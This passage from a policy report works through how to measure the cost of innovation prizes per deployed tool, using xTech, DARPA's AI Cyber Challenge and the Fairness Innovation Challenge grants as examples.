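where *P* is the prize money, *O* the organisers' costs, *L* the losing teams' work, *D* the number of deployed tools and *a* the share of them that would have appeared anyway.

Which costs to include depends on who is asking. A ministry with a fixed budget may care only about its own £1.5 million, which bought one additional tool. Someone asking whether the contest was good for society should also include the losing teams' work, because their engineers could have done something else. In this example, all the teams' work comes to about three times the prize, which is within the range of published estimates that large prizes attract 2 to 50 times their value in private money.

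Some of the losers' work still has value, since they may sell their tools elsewhere, publish their code or learn skills that they use in their next job. If half of the £2.22 million paid for work that was worth its cost, the figure in the last row falls to £2.61 million.

The last row also assumes that the second tool would have appeared just as early without the contest. If it would have arrived two years later, the contest deserves credit for those two years of use. If organisations use each tool for five years, the contest then adds seven years of use at about £530,000 for each year of use, instead of five at £744,000.

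The share of tools that would have appeared without a prize is the hardest number to estimate, and sponsors rarely try. They could follow teams that narrowly missed a prize, as the Air Force study did. A single contest has too few such teams, but a large programme could combine many contests. Stillman reports that xTech's evaluators had completed nearly 42,000 evaluations by February 2025, so the Army may already have the scores it would need.

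Cost per deployed tool is a poor measure for contests that mainly produce something else. DARPA listed $29.5 million in prizes for the AI Cyber Challenge, and only one finalist is known to have a successor system on which a named outside organisation relies. That works out to $29.5 million per tool, but the figure ignores the flaws that the teams found in widely used software. The cost per important flaw repaired would be more informative, but calculating it would require agreement on which flaws were important.

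Grant programmes have hidden costs too. The Fairness Innovation Challenge received 75 submissions for its four grants. If each took £4,000 of staff time to write, the applicants spent £300,000 competing for £465,000. Counting the cost of losing prize entries but not of rejected grant applications would make grants look cheaper than they are.
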